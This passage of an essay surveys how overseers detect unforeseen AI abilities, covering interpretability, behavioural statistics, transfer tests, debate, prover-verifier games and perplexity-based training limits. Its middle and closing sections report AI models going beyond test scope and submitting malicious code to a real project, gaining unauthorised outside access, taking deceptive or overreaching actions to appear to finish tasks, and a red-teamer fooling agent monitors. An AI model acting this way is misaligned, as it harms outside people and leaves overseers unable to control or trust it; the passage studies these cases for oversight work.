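The result shows that human experts can learn at least some of what AlphaZero learned, but not that each grandmaster learned one distinct new idea. Four people are a small sample, and they may have improved on the second set of puzzles partly because they had got used to the type of answer expected. The study also counted an answer as right only if it matched AlphaZero's.

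The search for concepts also relied on human assumptions. It could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, and it counted concepts as new if they were poorly represented in human games. The teaching filter discarded whatever a weaker network could not learn from examples. That makes sense for training grandmasters, but an overseer may be most concerned about the strategies that are hardest to teach.

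### Language models at the end of 2026

Language models can write out their reasoning, but that text can be incomplete or disappear. Liu and colleagues' game-playing model, for example, cut its explanations to almost nothing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

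This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. It used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activity and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

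Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual units are much easier to understand than the field had believed. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the units in the last layer of an early image network, but ordinary improvements to the design raised that to 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and understanding single units is still far from predicting a strategy that depends on thousands of them.

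One newer method doesn't require anyone to choose a concept first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of its activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Both copies received more reward for more accurate reconstructions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

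The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't ensure that a description means what a reader takes it to mean, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions are also limited to what ordinary language can express, so a strategy with no human name might be described as the nearest familiar one. And the method can't be applied directly to AlphaZero, because its network can't produce descriptions in language.

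Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activity directly.

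## Monitoring and testing for abilities nobody specified

Methods for reading a network's activity are still unreliable, so an overseer also has to watch what a system does and test it. For example, Baker and colleagues rewarded their agents only for hiding and seeking, so the reward did not measure the other skills the agents picked up during training.

### Three measurements that can mislead

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams improve equally, the average reward stays flat, as it does when neither improves. A team's reward can also fall despite a new skill, as when the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock every box.

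A rating shows whether a team has become stronger than its earlier versions, but not why. The seekers learned a new skill when they first used ramps, while the hiders countered box surfing mostly by doing more of what they could already do, which was lock boxes. Either change could raise a rating by the same amount, but only the seekers' ramp use is a new ability for an overseer to investigate.

Behavioural statistics reveal more. Baker and colleagues recorded the maximum distance any box or ramp moved, and how many objects of each type were locked, in the preparation phase and over the whole game. Fort building was clear in these statistics because the hiders moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. Box surfing, which surprised the designers far more, appeared only as a slight rise in box movement after preparation. A count of agents riding on moving boxes would have exposed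 it at once, but nobody had a reason to keep one before knowing that agents could surf.

Agents can also move objects a lot without any strategy. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. When the count covered only the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot, though OpenAI describes the movement as seemingly undirected. When the count also covered the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less. The designers could therefore raise or lower the movement statistic by changing what they counted.

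### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues proposed testing the agents on new tasks instead. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, reset the last layer of their networks, and trained them further on five tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with others that had been trained from scratch or first trained with count-based exploration.

| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
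|---|---|---|
| Object counting | watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went to each side | slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | discover the order in which four boxes must be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | slightly better than both |
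| Construction from a blueprint | put a box on each of one to four marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | enclose a cylinder with boxes | same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The counting test kept the trained network fixed and trained only a small added classifier, so it measured what information the network already encoded. The other four tests measured how quickly the agents could learn something new.

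The advantage on three tests was small, and each average came from only three training runs, or six for the blueprint test. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the arena, but not their skills, because those were too closely tied to hide-and-seek. This fits the shelter result, since the agents already built shelters in that game.

A poor result on a transfer test doesn't show that an ability is missing, because the agent may use the skill only in the situation where it learned it. The tests also share a limitation with the movement statistics. Baker and colleagues chose abilities they believed the agents might eventually acquire, so none of the five tests would have revealed surfing.

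### Testing as training proceeds

The researchers also ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. Performance on the navigation tasks, which depend on memory, improved during training. Performance on the building tasks was unrelated to the stage. The ability to count hidden objects seemed to appear and disappear. An overseer who tested only the finished agents would miss an ability that had disappeared by the end of training.

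Tests at successive checkpoints can catch such changes, but can miss them if the checkpoints are too far apart. In hide-and-seek, the seekers began using ramps after about 100 million games, and the hiders began locking the ramps after 110 million. Someone who saved both teams every 40 million games would have seen forts at 80 million and locked ramps at 120 million, but no seeker climbing into a fort. Playing the later seekers against the earlier hiders could have revealed that the seekers had learned to use ramps.

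Checkpoint tests also need tasks that the system still fails. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. It concluded from earlier trends and some information from Anthropic that the model was probably a normal step forward. That estimate is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a test that the model fails.

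### Reading unusual episodes

Reviewing recordings is the most direct way to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but finding rare behaviour this way can require a very large number of recordings. If an agent does something in one episode out of 10,000, a person who reviews 1,000 random episodes has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 episodes, and the reviewer still has to recognise the behaviour as important.

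Frequent behaviour is easier to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Its actions included submitting malicious code to a real software project. At that rate, a test of only ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

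Finding rarer cases took a much larger search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

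The second search is good evidence that few incidents of this kind remained undiscovered. But by then Anthropic knew what to look for, and the first stage would have missed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour that left no web address. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which might share blind spots with the models it was checking.

### Opponents, groups and delays

Researchers can train an opponent to find failures they haven't described in advance, as long as success can be measured. They used this method to find that KataGo, a Go program, misjudged rings of stones. If the opponent finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the search may have been too weak to find its failures.

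People can also play the opponent, and they can attack the monitoring as well as the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR therefore judged that a current model would find such an attack very difficult, because it needs written reasoning for hard tasks. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan attacks without writing anything down.

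Some harms, like the high prices set by pairs of pricing algorithms, appear only when agents interact, so an overseer has to test groups as well as single agents. Choosing the groups is difficult because ten different agents can form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 252 groups of five, even before anyone varies the task or the number of copies. A company can test the groups it plans to use, but outsiders may later combine its agents with others it has never seen.

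Since none of these methods is complete, an overseer can also restrict what a system may do until testing is finished. The restriction doesn't reveal new abilities, but it gives testers more time and limits the damage from whatever they have missed so far. It works only if it starts early enough, and public release may be too late because companies now use their strongest models internally first. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

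*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, out of concern that AI could come to improve itself.

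### Self-play that makes answers easier to check

Self-play can also help the overseer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who rewards the more convincing copy. Debate is a zero-sum game like Go, except that a judge decides the winner instead of the rules. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still pick the right side.

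The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when it saw only six random pixels of each picture. It identified 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the six pixels, one of them arguing for the true digit. The debaters could not show it a false pixel, so the setup favoured the honest debater more than ordinary argument would.

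In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in natural language, with debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without one. Language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. That year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models by self-play to win such debates and found that this made judges more accurate. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a single model to persuade the judge with no opponent.

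Debate's advantage is less clear when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges did better on every task with debate than with a single adviser. Compared with answering alone, debate helped judges when the debaters had extra information, but the results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics.

Prover-verifier games aim at answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on primary-school mathematics in repeated rounds:

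1. A small "verifier" learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately, although no person had taken part in the game. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check, but that model was right more often than the helpful prover.

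The sneaky prover became better at deceiving people too. This is a warning about training against a checker, and a reason not to release such a model. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier. Neither this method nor debate looks for unknown abilities, since both examine answers to questions that someone has already asked.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies now publish assessments that combine many of these methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. It also lists several ways this assessment could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

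A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models already scored too well on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think the monitoring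 was weaker than public evidence suggested.

This makes the conclusion fragile. If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, the argument weakens with each stronger model and relies on measurements of ability that have begun to saturate. The review was also fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

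METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

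### One number for capability

If separate tests keep running out, a single general measure is attractive. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities p₁ to p_n, its loss is

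L = -(log p₁ + ... + log p_n)/n

and its perplexity is e^L when the logarithms are natural. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has a loss of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.83. Lower is better for both.

With limits based on general measurements, an overseer doesn't have to guess which ability will appear next. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,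 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar call on 30 November for successive limits.

A falling loss can be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Scaling laws for board games have the same limitation, since they forecast a system's rating but not how it will play.

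Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Faisal reports figures that Kaplan used to show how much this matters. These figures are scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

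| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who watched only loss would have missed most of what the company's models learned in that time.

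Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their raw loss per token would look closer to any fixed limit.

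A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it would pass under any limit. An auditor would notice this, but there may be subtler tricks. Larsen et al. also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal, because an incomplete standard would slow development and companies could improve it later. A third party could make the results comparable by testing every company's models on the same data.

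Kaplan's objection is harder to answer, since a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead combine a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures cover more than loss does, but the capability score still depends on which tests someone chose to include.

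### Abilities missing from the list

Companies' safety frameworks mostly start from lists of abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three "tracked" areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists "research" areas, such as long-range autonomy and hiding abilities from testers, which the company studies but has not yet given thresholds of the same kind. A new ability can therefore enter the framework, but only after someone recognises it and decides it could cause severe harm.

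California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition covers an unforeseen ability that leads to such an incident, but not high prices that spread a loss thinly over millions of customers.

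Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such reports can reveal abilities that no test had targeted, but only after an incident has happened and only if the developer notices it.

SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. A computation threshold avoids the need for a list of abilities, but better training methods can produce highly capable models that stay below it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) relies less on a fixed list. It names four risks and also requires the companies that sign it to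 look for others that could arise from their models. This approach fits the results of self-play experiments better, but it depends on having good methods for finding those risks.

### How far are games a guide?

One can object that all this relies too heavily on evidence from games. Go has fixed rules, an exact simulator and an undisputed winner, so researchers can replay a position a million times and know every result. A model that gives medical advice or plans a company's strategy has none of these, and its mistakes may take years to show.

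METR's findings about real AI agents support this objection. Where progress was easy to check, as in rewriting software or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. Mythos 5 likewise made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task. If reinforcement learning builds abilities mainly where a program can score the result, anyone judging by games will overestimate how fast other abilities develop. Even the hide-and-seek agents carried little of their skill over to new tasks in the same simulator.

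Code and mathematics already share the most important features of games. A test suite or proof checker marks an answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The resulting problems also look similar to those seen in games. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. Like the seekers that surfed on boxes, these agents had found a way to succeed that their designers did not intend.

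The evidence for the reply is strongest on this last point and weaker on arms races. Much reinforcement learning on code and mathematics uses a fixed set of problems, with no opponent to make them harder as the model improves. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, so games in which agents compete for control are a poor guide to how often models will try to seize it.

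However, the boundary between the two kinds of task can move. Debate and prover-verifier games are meant to produce a usable score where no program can mark the answer. If they work on harder questions, developers will be able to train models on those questions in the same way, and the lessons from games will apply to more of what the models learn.
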